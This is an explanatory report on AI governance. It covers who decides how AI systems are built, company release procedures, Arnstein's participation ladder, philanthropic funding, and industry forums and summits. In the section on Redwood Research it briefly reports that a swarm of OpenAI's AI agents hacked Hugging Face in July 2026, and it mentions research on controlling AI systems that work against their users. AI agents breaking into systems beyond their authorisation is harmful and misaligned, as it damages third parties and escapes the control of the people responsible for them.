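# Who participates in AI governance, and who influences how AI systems are built

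## How AI development decisions are made and what it means to take part

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, agreements and company rules that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the processes that produce them. Many people take part, including legislators who pass laws, engineers on standards committees who write technical specifications, charities that publish proposals and diplomats who hold summits. A much smaller set of organisations builds the AI systems, and their staff decide most of what a system learns, what it refuses to do and who can use it.

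Those organisations are nearly all companies. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, industry produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 (91.6%), including 19 from OpenAI, 12 from Google and 11 from Alibaba. Academia produced one, and the other seven came from collaborations between industry and academia or from other kinds of organisation. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand for technical advances, historical significance or heavy citation, so the list omits many small university models, but it is a reasonable guide to the most capable systems.

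### Seven decisions and who makes them

A development decision is a choice about a system's purpose, data, training, testing, safeguards, release or withdrawal. The decisions come up in roughly the following order, though developers (the companies that build AI systems) often double back:

1. Purpose. Executives decide what the system is for, which customers it should serve and how much money and computing power to spend on it.
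2. Data. Research and data teams choose the text, images and code to train on, within whatever limits the company's lawyers set.
3. Training. Researchers and engineers pick the size and design of the model, then the behaviour to reward in later rounds of training.
4. Testing. Evaluation staff choose which dangers to look for and how hard to look. They sometimes bring in outside testers.
5. Safeguards. Safety, security and product teams build the filters, the monitoring of use, and the protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy).
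6. Release. Senior executives decide whether to release the model, when, and in what form: through a paid interface, say, or as weights that anyone can download.
7. Later changes. Product and safety teams adjust the model and its rules after release. Executives step in for the big changes, such as withdrawing it.

Outsiders can follow the later steps of AI development much better than the early ones. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, compares the published policies of twelve developers. The shared elements include danger thresholds that trigger new protections, security for the model weights, and limits on deployment. The public record on data and training is thinner. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how much data they used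 to train several of their most resource-intensive models. If an advocacy group persuaded one of these companies to drop a dataset, nobody outside could easily confirm it.

Two companies have published their procedures for deciding whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In May, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that this framework remains the foundation of its approach and published a second document that applies parts of it to Californian and EU requirements.

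Anthropic's procedure has more steps. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts assess the risks and draft a report. Colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders comment on it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body of trustees with a role in the company's governance) learn of the decision afterwards. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other AI systems already pose, the board and the trust must approve the report. In some circumstances the company must also commission outside reviewers, who publish their criticisms but have no power under the policy to stop a release.

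AI companies disagree about whether any outsider should have the power to block a deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* contrasts two proposals from mid-2026. OpenAI's plan for federal rules includes an outside evaluator that cannot block a deployment, while Anthropic proposed a testing regime in which the government could block or reverse one.

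### The participants

*Multistakeholderism* (Raymond and DeNardis, 2015) sorts the participants in global governance into four classes: states, intergovernmental organisations such as the UN, firms, and civil society. Civil society consists of non-profit groups outside government and business, such as rights organisations, consumer groups and trade unions. *AI Governance* (2025), by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, also counts academics and whistleblowers as civil society. Philanthropies are hard to classify because they fund some of the other participants. Most people who use AI systems, or about whom those systems help make decisions, belong to no organisation that takes part in governance. Developers are often advised to involve these people, but a survey of practitioners, *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), found disconnects between the guidance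 and current practice.

When an AI developer takes part in a forum, it normally sends someone from its policy or government-affairs team, whose job is to present the company's position and report back. Executives and engineers, rather than that representative, choose training data and approve releases, and they may never hear what people said at the forum. A company's name on an attendance list is therefore weak evidence that anyone with decision authority (the power to make, block or reverse a decision) heard the discussion.

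### Where multi-stakeholder processes come from

Many AI forums describe themselves as multi-stakeholder, meaning that they bring governments, companies, civil society and experts together, usually without equal powers. The model comes from internet governance, but the term originally did not. According to the Internet Governance Project's *The Power to Govern Ourselves* (2024), a conference keynote, nobody used it in founding ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates domain names; people there talked about "privatization". The term seems to have come from UN summits of the 1990s. The internet community adopted it between 2002 and 2005, during the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, when many governments were disputing ICANN's right to make global policy. Progress in Political Economy's *Norms in a Post-Hegemonic World Order* gives a more critical history, in which the idea served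 from the beginning to present corporations as legitimate political actors.

The summit's definition of internet governance is still in use. It came from the Working Group on Internet Governance (2005), whose 40 members came from governments, business and civil society and took part on an equal footing. The group described internet governance as the work of all three "in their respective roles". It listed lawmaking and treaty-making among the roles of governments, self-regulation among those of business, and awareness-raising among those of civil society. According to ITU (2013), the summit adopted the definition, and according to CENTR's *What is Internet Governance?*, a UN review reaffirmed it in 2025. The Internet Governance Forum, the annual UN meeting that grew out of the same process, is open to everyone and makes no decisions. The Internet Society's *Internet Governance* (2013) describes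 this openness as an advantage for dialogue but a poor fit for a body that has to make decisions.

AI forums have the same ambiguity. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that they are multi-stakeholder in form, but states keep control of the agenda, the negotiations and the implementation of agreements. The Carnegie Council's *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* adds that organisers often don't make clear whether an initiative is consultative or can enforce anything. The keynote's question, "who decides?", is a good test for all such processes, because inviting many people to a meeting doesn't determine who makes the decisions.

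### Arnstein's ladder

Decades earlier, *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) set out a more detailed version of that test, ranking eight kinds of participation by how much power they give citizens over the result. Arnstein, an American planner, had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods, and drew many of her examples from it.

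| Rung | Arnstein's grouping | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Nonparticipation | Officials put people on rubber-stamp committees to win their support |
| 2. Therapy | Nonparticipation | Officials set out to "cure" the participants instead of the problem |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Officials tell people what is planned, with no channel for reply |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Officials ask for views, with no duty to act on them |
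| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Citizens advise, sometimes from a few board seats; officials keep the right to decide |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Both sides negotiate and share decisions under rules neither can change alone |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Citizens hold a majority of seats, or a veto |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Citizens run the programme and set its policy |

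Arnstein's cases show most clearly how far apart the rungs of her ladder are. In New Haven, officials told 300 residents that a mass meeting was itself participation in planning, then asked for a show of hands on items such as a health clinic. In Philadelphia, residents threatened to protest against the city's grant application and rewrote its section on participation. They won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for their own organisation and staff, and the right to keep any plan from going to the city council until the two sides had settled their differences, though the council still had the final veto. By Arnstein's count, only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared power to any significant degree, and all but one of those did so only after angry demands from residents.

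Sherry Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder of citizen participation is a simplification. Real programmes might need 150 rungs, and neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc. The ladder also leaves out obstacles to participation, including racism and paternalism among officials and a lack of money and knowledge in poor communities. *The Right to AI* (2025) adapts the ladder to AI, using four tiers. In the top tier, citizens might own training data through cooperatives and oversee deployment and audits through assemblies.

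When the ladder is applied to AI, the same people can be on different rungs at once, because it measures power over a particular decision. A user panel might have full control over a chatbot's tone but no say over its release. People on a low rung can also influence a decision without having formal power over it. In Denver, planners only consulted residents, which is rung four. They had assumed that residents whom local shopkeepers overcharged needed consumer education, but the residents explained that those shops also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques. The planners agreed to create credit institutions instead.

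### Four questions about influence

For any route by which outsiders try to affect AI development, it helps to ask four things separately:

1. Was the group present?
2. Did anyone record its view?
3. Did a text change, such as a law, a standard or a company policy?
4. Did a developer's conduct change?

In a hypothetical case, a parents' association attends a government workshop on companion chatbots and asks that developers consult child psychologists before release. The organisers might leave the request out of their summary, or include it but publish the final guidance unchanged. The guidance might gain a sentence on psychologists, which the developer has no obligation to follow and ignores. Or the developer might hire the psychologists because its lawyers had insisted on it a month before the workshop. In that last version, the association attended, the summary and guidance included its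 request, and the developer did what it asked, but the association had no influence on the developer.

A participant has influence when a rule or a developer's conduct changes in a way that it would not have without them. Showing this requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, based on evidence such as an earlier draft, a similar developer that faced no such pressure, or internal records of when and why the decision was made. Checking only published drafts and forum attendance can miss real influence. A lobbyist who gets a clause removed before a draft is published leaves no visible change in the text, and a lawsuit can change a company's conduct even if the person who filed it never attended a forum.

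Evidence of this kind is scarce. *Regulating Reality* (2025), a study of governance for AI-generated media, says the link between multi-stakeholder collaboration and meaningful governance is difficult to evaluate. Renaissance Numérique notes that policymakers rarely tell participants in consultations how they used the input, so even the step from the second question to the third is often unclear.

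### Two complaints about a gap

People who say that AI governance has lost touch with AI development sometimes mean that funders and advocates deliberate among themselves, without the people who build AI. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet* makes a related point about governments: the authority to set rules and the capability to build AI belong to different actors, and no stable arrangement connects them.

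The other, nearly opposite complaint is that the builders' companies dominate governance while everyone else only gets to comment. *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, which Erman and Furendal wrote while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, argues that AI companies are far more prominent in global AI governance than civil society groups. The companies' research papers inform regulation, and OpenAI's chief executive advised a US Senate subcommittee and met privately with American lawmakers and several European leaders.

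Some complain that AI governance meetings include too few of the people who build AI, and others that companies already dominate them. Inviting more builders would address the first complaint but could make the second problem worse. Both complaints can be true of the same meeting, since a developer's policy staff may shape a text that the engineers whose work it concerns have never heard of. "The private sector" is therefore too broad a category to show who is missing, and the NYU Center on International Cooperation likewise lists the assumption of a unified private sector among the flawed premises of current frameworks.

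### The case for inclusion and the case for expertise

Erman and Furendal draw on political theory to define governance as democratic to the extent that the people affected by decisions have a direct or indirect say in them, on equal terms. They must have a say in the goals as well as the means, so a company that produced good outcomes on its own wouldn't meet this standard. A more practical argument for including affected people is that they know things designers don't. Renaissance Numérique cites the example of the Dutch tax authority, whose fraud-detection system turned out to discriminate.

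The Internet Governance Project points out, however, that most people lack the time and training to follow every technical dispute. *The Right to AI* itself keeps a place for specialists in fields such as healthcare and aviation, where a mistake by the public could kill someone. Erman and Furendal accept that regulators of a fast-moving technology may need to listen to technical experts, but they worry about who those experts work for. People who work for AI developers hold much of the relevant knowledge, so deferring to experts can become deferring to companies. This risks regulatory capture, where rules come to serve the industry they regulate.

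Nobody authorised AI companies to speak for the public, and most advocacy groups are unelected too. Arnstein reported that the residents who took part in Model Cities were often more upwardly mobile than the neighbours they represented. One solution is to delegate authority, as states did when they gave the Red Cross a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to monitor humanitarian law. Erman and Furendal think some non-profit groups could one day receive comparable authority over AI.

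Much of the disagreement is about which part of a decision is technical. Whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon is a question for specialists, and a public vote would not help answer it. How much of that risk to accept in return for the model's benefits is not a purely technical question. Anthropic's risk reports have to address both, and the same two company officers normally approve the answers. The knowledge of the company's experts is a strong reason to trust the officers on how dangerous the model is, but a much weaker reason to trust them on how much risk to accept.

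## Philanthropies: what their money pays for and what it can influence

Much of the expertise on advanced AI is in the companies that build it. Philanthropies (foundations and rich individuals who give money for public purposes) fund a good deal of the rest. Their grants support researchers who test models, advocates who help draft bills, and charities that respond to government consultations. Hardly any of these funders have formal power over development decisions, so any influence they have depends on what other people do with the work they fund.

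### From a grant to a decision

Several people have to act before a grant can affect how anyone builds an AI system. First a funder picks a problem, often by publishing a call for proposals. An organisation applies, a grantmaker investigates it and recommends a sum, and the organisation spends the money on salaries, fellowships, computing power or perhaps a conference. If all goes well, this produces something others can use, such as a submission to a regulator, a draft bill or a way of testing models. A legislator or company executive then has to use it. The funder has a lot of control over the first steps but hardly any over this last one.

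Coefficient Giving is a large American funder that was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its *Request for Proposals*, which closed in January 2026, offered money for research, training and mentorship that would reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. According to Granted AI, a service that lists grants, the six subject areas included regulation, international cooperation, legal liability and the internal safety policies of leading developers. The funder was therefore willing to pay for attempts to change company practice directly, as well as through regulation.

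A grant to Redwood Research can be traced further in the public record than most. Redwood is a non-profit laboratory that studies, among other things, how to control AI systems that may be working against their users. Coefficient Giving helped Redwood get started and gave it $36 million in November 2025, according to Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside organisations to analyse the breach. Redwood's chief scientist helped conduct an independent investigation, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Coefficient Giving's staff have since recommended more than $70 million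 over two years for Redwood to expand.

Philanthropic money funded Redwood, which employed the investigators, but OpenAI chose to let them in, and no grant could have obliged it to. Neither account identifies a safeguard or policy that OpenAI changed because of what Redwood found. The grant plausibly made it possible for OpenAI to invite someone competent. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that such infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He has an obvious interest in thinking so, but he also pointed out that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff.

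### The main funders

In 2011, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched what became Coefficient Giving, and their fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and farm animal welfare. It gave over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). More than $200 million of that came from other donors, according to an interview with Tuna by Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre.

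Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Much of this money pays for technical research rather than AI governance. The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, which studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend. Another $68 million over three years went to Epoch AI, whose list of notable models is the basis for Stanford HAI's count of who builds them.

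The grantmaking has sped up too. Coefficient Giving took twelve days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that would draw top mathematicians into AI safety. A typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The speed is useful if transformative AI may be only a few years away, as the funder's leadership thinks. The approval process also lets a few staff make very large choices about which organisations exist.

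The older American foundations have mostly entered AI governance through a coalition called Humanity AI. Ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar Network, will spend $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Their five priorities are democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Each member must make grants in at least one, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence*. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, said the stakes were too high to leave decisions to "a handful of companies".

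Members make most of these grants through their own programmes. MacArthur, for instance, is starting one on AI and the workforce. A smaller pooled fund made its first awards in May 2026. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports that twelve organisations shared $8 million and that the coalition set aside another $10 million for an open call. Most recipients got $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute, for policy research on labour and climate, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, for civil-rights advocacy. The largest award, $3 million, supports a project led by the research group Data & Society that will start with discussions in public libraries about how communities could have a say over AI.

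The Future of Life Institute makes grants and also campaigns in its own name. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Much of its wealth came from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency, worth about $665 million, from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. The European AI & Society Fund pools money from European and American foundations and passes it to civil society groups that work on AI policy in Europe.

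### How the sums compare

Until recently the amounts were small. Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, estimated that private foundations in the US granted just over $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023. About a third of that, or roughly $17 million a year, was for governance and policy. Deb worked at Omidyar Network, and the paper urged foundations to fund a prototype of a forerunner to an international AI regulator, but the estimate is based on a public directory of grants. Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, although some of that might have gone to similar work anyway.

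AI developers handle much larger sums than the philanthropies. Alongside *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 billion in about a week, which is roughly what Coefficient Giving has committed to AI for all of 2026. Comparable figures for each company's development spending are harder to find. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, cite an estimate of $763 billion for total American investment in AI, which covers far more than the leading developers.

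Total spending is a poor guide to whom policymakers listen to. Philanthropic spending looks much larger when compared with lobbying, since even the largest technology companies each report spending at most tens of millions of dollars a year on federal lobbying. But American charities face legal limits on lobbying, and a grant for alignment research doesn't get the funder meetings with senators.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

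Open Philanthropy once tried to influence an AI developer much more directly. Its *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid at $10 million a year for three years. The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, who would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work jointly with one other director. OpenAI was then a non-profit, and Open Philanthropy took no equity.

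OpenAI first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the larger partnership. The funder acknowledged that it was paying for influence more than for research, writing that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within about twenty years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

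The same page disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before publication. The Amodeis later left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, thought OpenAI gained more than Open Philanthropy did from exchanging a board seat for a grant. Hoffman argued that if the money was too little to matter to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted a leading safety funder's public endorsement, which would mean the developer was influencing the funder. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

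Open Philanthropy sensibly chose to judge the partnership by whether it produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", but the grant's influence on what OpenAI built remains unproven. OpenAI listed Karnofsky on its board in 2018, and he left in 2021, two years before the board briefly dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. A commenter in the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* recalled that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged other leaders to spend time on them, though the commenter warned that it is "pretty tough" to show what a single board member changed. A board vote carries more decision authority than any grant to a think tank can buy, but Karnofsky could have encouraged colleagues to think about safety without changing any decision.

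Some people who fund AI safety work have bought shares in a developer rather than giving it a grant. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's $124 million first investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. A developer may listen to investors more than to grantmakers, but investors also profit when the company grows, a conflict of interest that Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant at least avoided.

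### Developers as funders

AI companies and their owners are becoming some of the largest funders in the field. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit parent took the name OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business and received a stake of about 26 percent. According to a New York Times account of the foundation's tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with $167 billion in shares and rights to shares, more than the Gates Foundation has.

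The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, up from $7.6 million in 2024 according to a filing by OpenAI. The 2025 figure is less than 0.03 percent of its assets, though it had held its stake in OpenAI for only two months. American private foundations generally have to pay out 5 percent a year, which on these assets would be over $8 billion. The rule doesn't apply here because the foundation legally qualifies as a public charity, as Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* Its giving has since increased. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, puts the grants approved over the previous eight months at $1 billion, of which the foundation had paid out several hundred million.

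Some of this money will go to people who check AI systems. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor, who chairs the foundation's board, lists independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic safety research among its priorities. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads this work. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) found that all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Much the same people therefore oversee the release of OpenAI's models and the charity that plans to pay outsiders to test them. Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition of critics, asked whether the foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Taylor argues that the arrangement ties charity to commercial success, since a more valuable company means more to give away.

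OpenAI also makes grants itself. In August 2026, it announced in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* that it would fund 14 projects by independent organisations to test, challenge and build on a policy paper it had published in April. The recipients are free to disagree with the paper, but OpenAI chose the paper they start from. Critics of an earlier $2 million programme for research on AI harms called it "grantwashing", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. They feared that small grants would give researchers a conflict of interest while leaving the largest risks unexamined.

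The money at Anthropic belongs to individuals, mainly founders and employees. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors together might hold $400 billion for philanthropy at current valuations. Spending a tenth of that each year would mean about $40 billion in annual grants, roughly five times what the Gates Foundation gives. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, replied that the wealthy have tended to give closer to 1 or 1.5 percent. He expects many new donors to put their money in donor-advised funds, which bring an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for giving the money away. Berger thought these funds paid out more than that, around 20 percent a year on average.

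Coefficient Giving is likely to receive some of the Anthropic money. Berger told Smith that it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and its donors' choices seem unpredictable even to him. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. A test result that delayed a major product could, in principle, reduce the testers' grants the following year. This gives grantees an incentive to be lenient with developers, though it doesn't prove that any have been.

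### Agendas, dependence and fellowships

Reich defines large-scale philanthropy as directing private assets towards public influence. He regards it as a form of power that the public subsidises through tax breaks. He would accept it where donors pay for long experiments that markets and governments won't try, and then ask democratic institutions to adopt the ones that work. Berger sees philanthropy as individuals giving money away to realise their own idea of the good, for which they shouldn't need the public's permission. His best examples are people whom elections leave out, such as those who would benefit from a malaria vaccine. Most of them can't vote in the United States or pay much for the vaccine.

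Reich seems to have the stronger argument on grants for AI governance. People can refuse a vaccine that a philanthropy pays for, but a change in the law affects everybody. However, companies also spend private money to shape AI rules, so the departure of philanthropies would not by itself make the policy debate more democratic.

The funders' priorities matter because the sums are so uneven. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments for 2026 are about ten times Humanity AI's average annual pledge. Coefficient Giving prioritises catastrophic risks, which it took an early interest in through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good with each dollar. The Humanity AI foundations are more concerned with workers, artists, schools and civil rights. An organisation that studies loss of control over AI agents therefore has much more money available to it than one that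 helps warehouse workers contest automated schedules. Computing power and machine-learning researchers cost far more than organisers do, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but it probably still affects which problems have full-time experts by the time a legislature takes an interest.

Grantees can also come to depend on a single donor. Open Philanthropy noted in 2017 that a grantee which gets most of its money from one source may end up accountable mainly to that source. It was comfortable with the OpenAI grant partly because OpenAI had plenty of other income, which it said was less true of its other grantees in the field. The usual reply is that the alternatives are worse. Berger told Smith that, with the companies, "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves", and that governments move too slowly to build the expertise in time. This is a good argument for philanthropic money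 over company money, but a weaker one for relying on a single philanthropy, especially one whose future donors may work for a developer.

Grantees' behaviour gives mixed evidence about whether funding affects their independence. PICO California, a faith-based organising network, received $450,000 from the OpenAI Foundation while belonging to the coalition that criticises the foundation. Its director told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the grant came with no unusual limits on advocacy and that the network would stay in the coalition. He also said it would urge the foundation to make more grants, a criticism that a funder can easily accept. TechEquity, whose founder dismissed the foundation as "a glorified corporate social responsibility program", had another source of money and later received $500,000 from Humanity AI. Having several funders with different interests may protect a grantee's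 independence better than relying on the good intentions of one.

Disclosure is the other common reply to concerns about conflicts of interest. Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants, and the 2017 page was unusually open about personal ties. But the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* was compiled from those public grants, and its compiler did not know the total of the non-public ones. Even full disclosure would not remove the conflicts.

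The sharpest dispute has been over funding for policy staff. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping to fund AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics objected that a private funder was staffing the offices that would write AI rules, and that its fellows would shift attention from present harms such as discrimination to speculative catastrophes. Defenders of such schemes answer that Congress is short of technical staff, and that the host office chooses the fellow and directs the work. Both arguments concern the same advantage, which is that a fellow can work near a lawmaker and so be much closer to decisions than most grantees.

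Berger sees a similar but longer path, in which regulators eventually hire the experts whom philanthropies have trained. Fellows' placements and later careers are easy to count, but it would be much better evidence of influence if a fellow proposed a clause that the legislator would not otherwise have sought.

### Changes at OpenAI that outsiders sought

Two episodes at OpenAI come closer to that standard. In 2025, while considering how to restructure, the company convened a temporary commission of non-profit leaders, including Robert Ross, formerly of the California Endowment, and the labour organiser Dolores Huerta. The commission held forums across California and gave the company non-binding advice. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that it recommended a fund for community groups, more transparency and a clearer separation between the charity and the business.

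OpenAI created the fund with $50 million, and OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced another $50 million for 163 non-profits this October. In Arnstein's terms, the participation was placation, because the participants advised and the company decided. They probably influenced how OpenAI gave away some of its money, but there is little sign that they changed who controls the rest. The foundation's and the company's boards still overlapped almost completely after the restructuring. The fund has no role in how the company trains or releases its models.

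The other episode involved a more hostile group, a coalition called Eyes on OpenAI. More than 60 organisations, including the San Francisco Foundation, joined it after the company explored ending non-profit control. The non-profit kept formal control, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached oversight conditions when they approved the restructuring. This is the more likely case of real influence, because the outcome differed from the plan the coalition had opposed. It is uncertain how much the coalition contributed, because the attorneys general had their own legal duty to protect charitable assets and Elon Musk was challenging the restructuring in court at the same time. OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed several critics, including the San Francisco Foundation, for internal messages about organising and funding, and looked for links to Musk.

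## Membership bodies, summits and the UN dialogue

The coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring could appeal to two attorneys general with legal power over the company. Most outsiders have no such official to turn to. They are more likely to get a place in a membership body, a summit or a UN meeting. Companies, governments and civil society discuss AI in these forums, but the forums have no power to give developers orders.

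### How a forum without binding powers works

Governments host the AI summits, the UN General Assembly created the UN's dialogue, and companies founded the two best-known membership bodies. Whoever convenes a forum usually pays much of the cost, and their staff choose the topics and speakers months ahead. Outsiders have the best chance of changing the result at this stage, because a subject left off the agenda seldom appears in the closing text.

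Summits usually end with a declaration. Diplomats negotiate most of the wording before the event, and governments then sign it or refuse. A government whose signature the host badly wants can hold out for weaker language, so declarations tend towards what everyone already accepts. Other meetings end with a chair's summary, in which the chairs record what they heard. It needs nobody's agreement and commits no government to anything. Membership bodies mostly publish guidance, which their members can follow or ignore.

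People who may not have attended the meetings decide how these texts are used. A ministry might copy a phrase from a declaration into a bill, or an engineer might use a membership body's guidance as a checklist. Usually nobody is responsible for finding out whether this happens.

### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 as a non-profit where AI companies would work out good practice with researchers and advocacy groups. Apple joined a few months later. The membership grew to about a hundred organisations, more than half of them non-profits, and the companies gave half the seats on the early board to people from outside industry. Companies and foundations fund the Partnership. Civil society groups on the board can vote on what the Partnership does, but not on what its member companies build.

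Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. It wrote in its resignation letter that it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically, and that it saw a shrinking role for civil society groups within the organisation. Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance. The Partnership was unlikely to adopt that position while its members included companies that sold facial recognition.

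This account comes from one dissatisfied member, and a group that wants a ban will probably be disappointed by any consensus body. But Access Now saw the Partnership from the inside, and its main complaint was about the companies' conduct, which is the hardest thing for an outsider to judge.

The best evidence that the Partnership has influenced companies concerns synthetic media, meaning images, audio and video made with AI. In 2023, it published a framework of responsible practices for synthetic media. OpenAI, TikTok, Adobe and the BBC were among the first to sign up, and supporters later published case studies of how they had applied the framework, so the guidance did reach people who work on products. However, the companies were writing about themselves, and some of what they described might have happened anyway, since Adobe had started its own project in 2019 to record where images come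 from. The Partnership has also published guidance on releasing large models safely and helped start a public database of AI incidents, which researchers can use whether or not any member company changes its behaviour.

In July 2026, at a UN session she co-chaired, Rebecca Finlay, who leads the Partnership, announced a new attempt to track adoption called the Global AI Progress Hub. According to the session transcript (United Nations, *Thematic discussion 3*), the Hub is a public platform where organisations can report their progress against a common framework. It could supply some of the missing evidence if companies report specific changes and outsiders can check them, but it will add little to the case studies if companies only describe their good intentions.

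### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Only companies that develop the most capable models can be members, and civil society has no seats. The Forum publishes technical reports on subjects such as testing models for dangerous capabilities. In 2025, its members agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities and threats. The Forum and several philanthropic donors, including Jaan Tallinn, also created a fund of more than $10 million for safety research by outsiders.

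The Frontier Model Forum has the advantage that its members can act on what they agree. If safety researchers from rival companies agree on a better way to run a test, they can start using it without persuading a legislature or an advocacy group. The members also know things about their own models that they would hesitate to say in front of critics. But nobody in the Forum represents the people who would bear the risks, and the members share some interests that the public may not, such as keeping legal requirements light. Outsiders generally have to rely on the companies to tell them whether a Forum report changed a testing procedure.

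### Four summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government held the first in a series of international AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three.

| Summit | Attendance | Civil society's access | Closing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | About 150 people, by invitation | A few invited groups | 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of the most capable AI |
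| Seoul, May 2024 | A smaller meeting, partly online | Invited groups only | Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration |
| Paris, February 2025 | More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries | Steering committee and working groups, with restricted access to the main event | About 60 countries signed; the US and the UK refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Open to the general public | Sessions on the official programme, but no entry on the day of the prime minister's speech | More than 90 countries signed, including the US and China |

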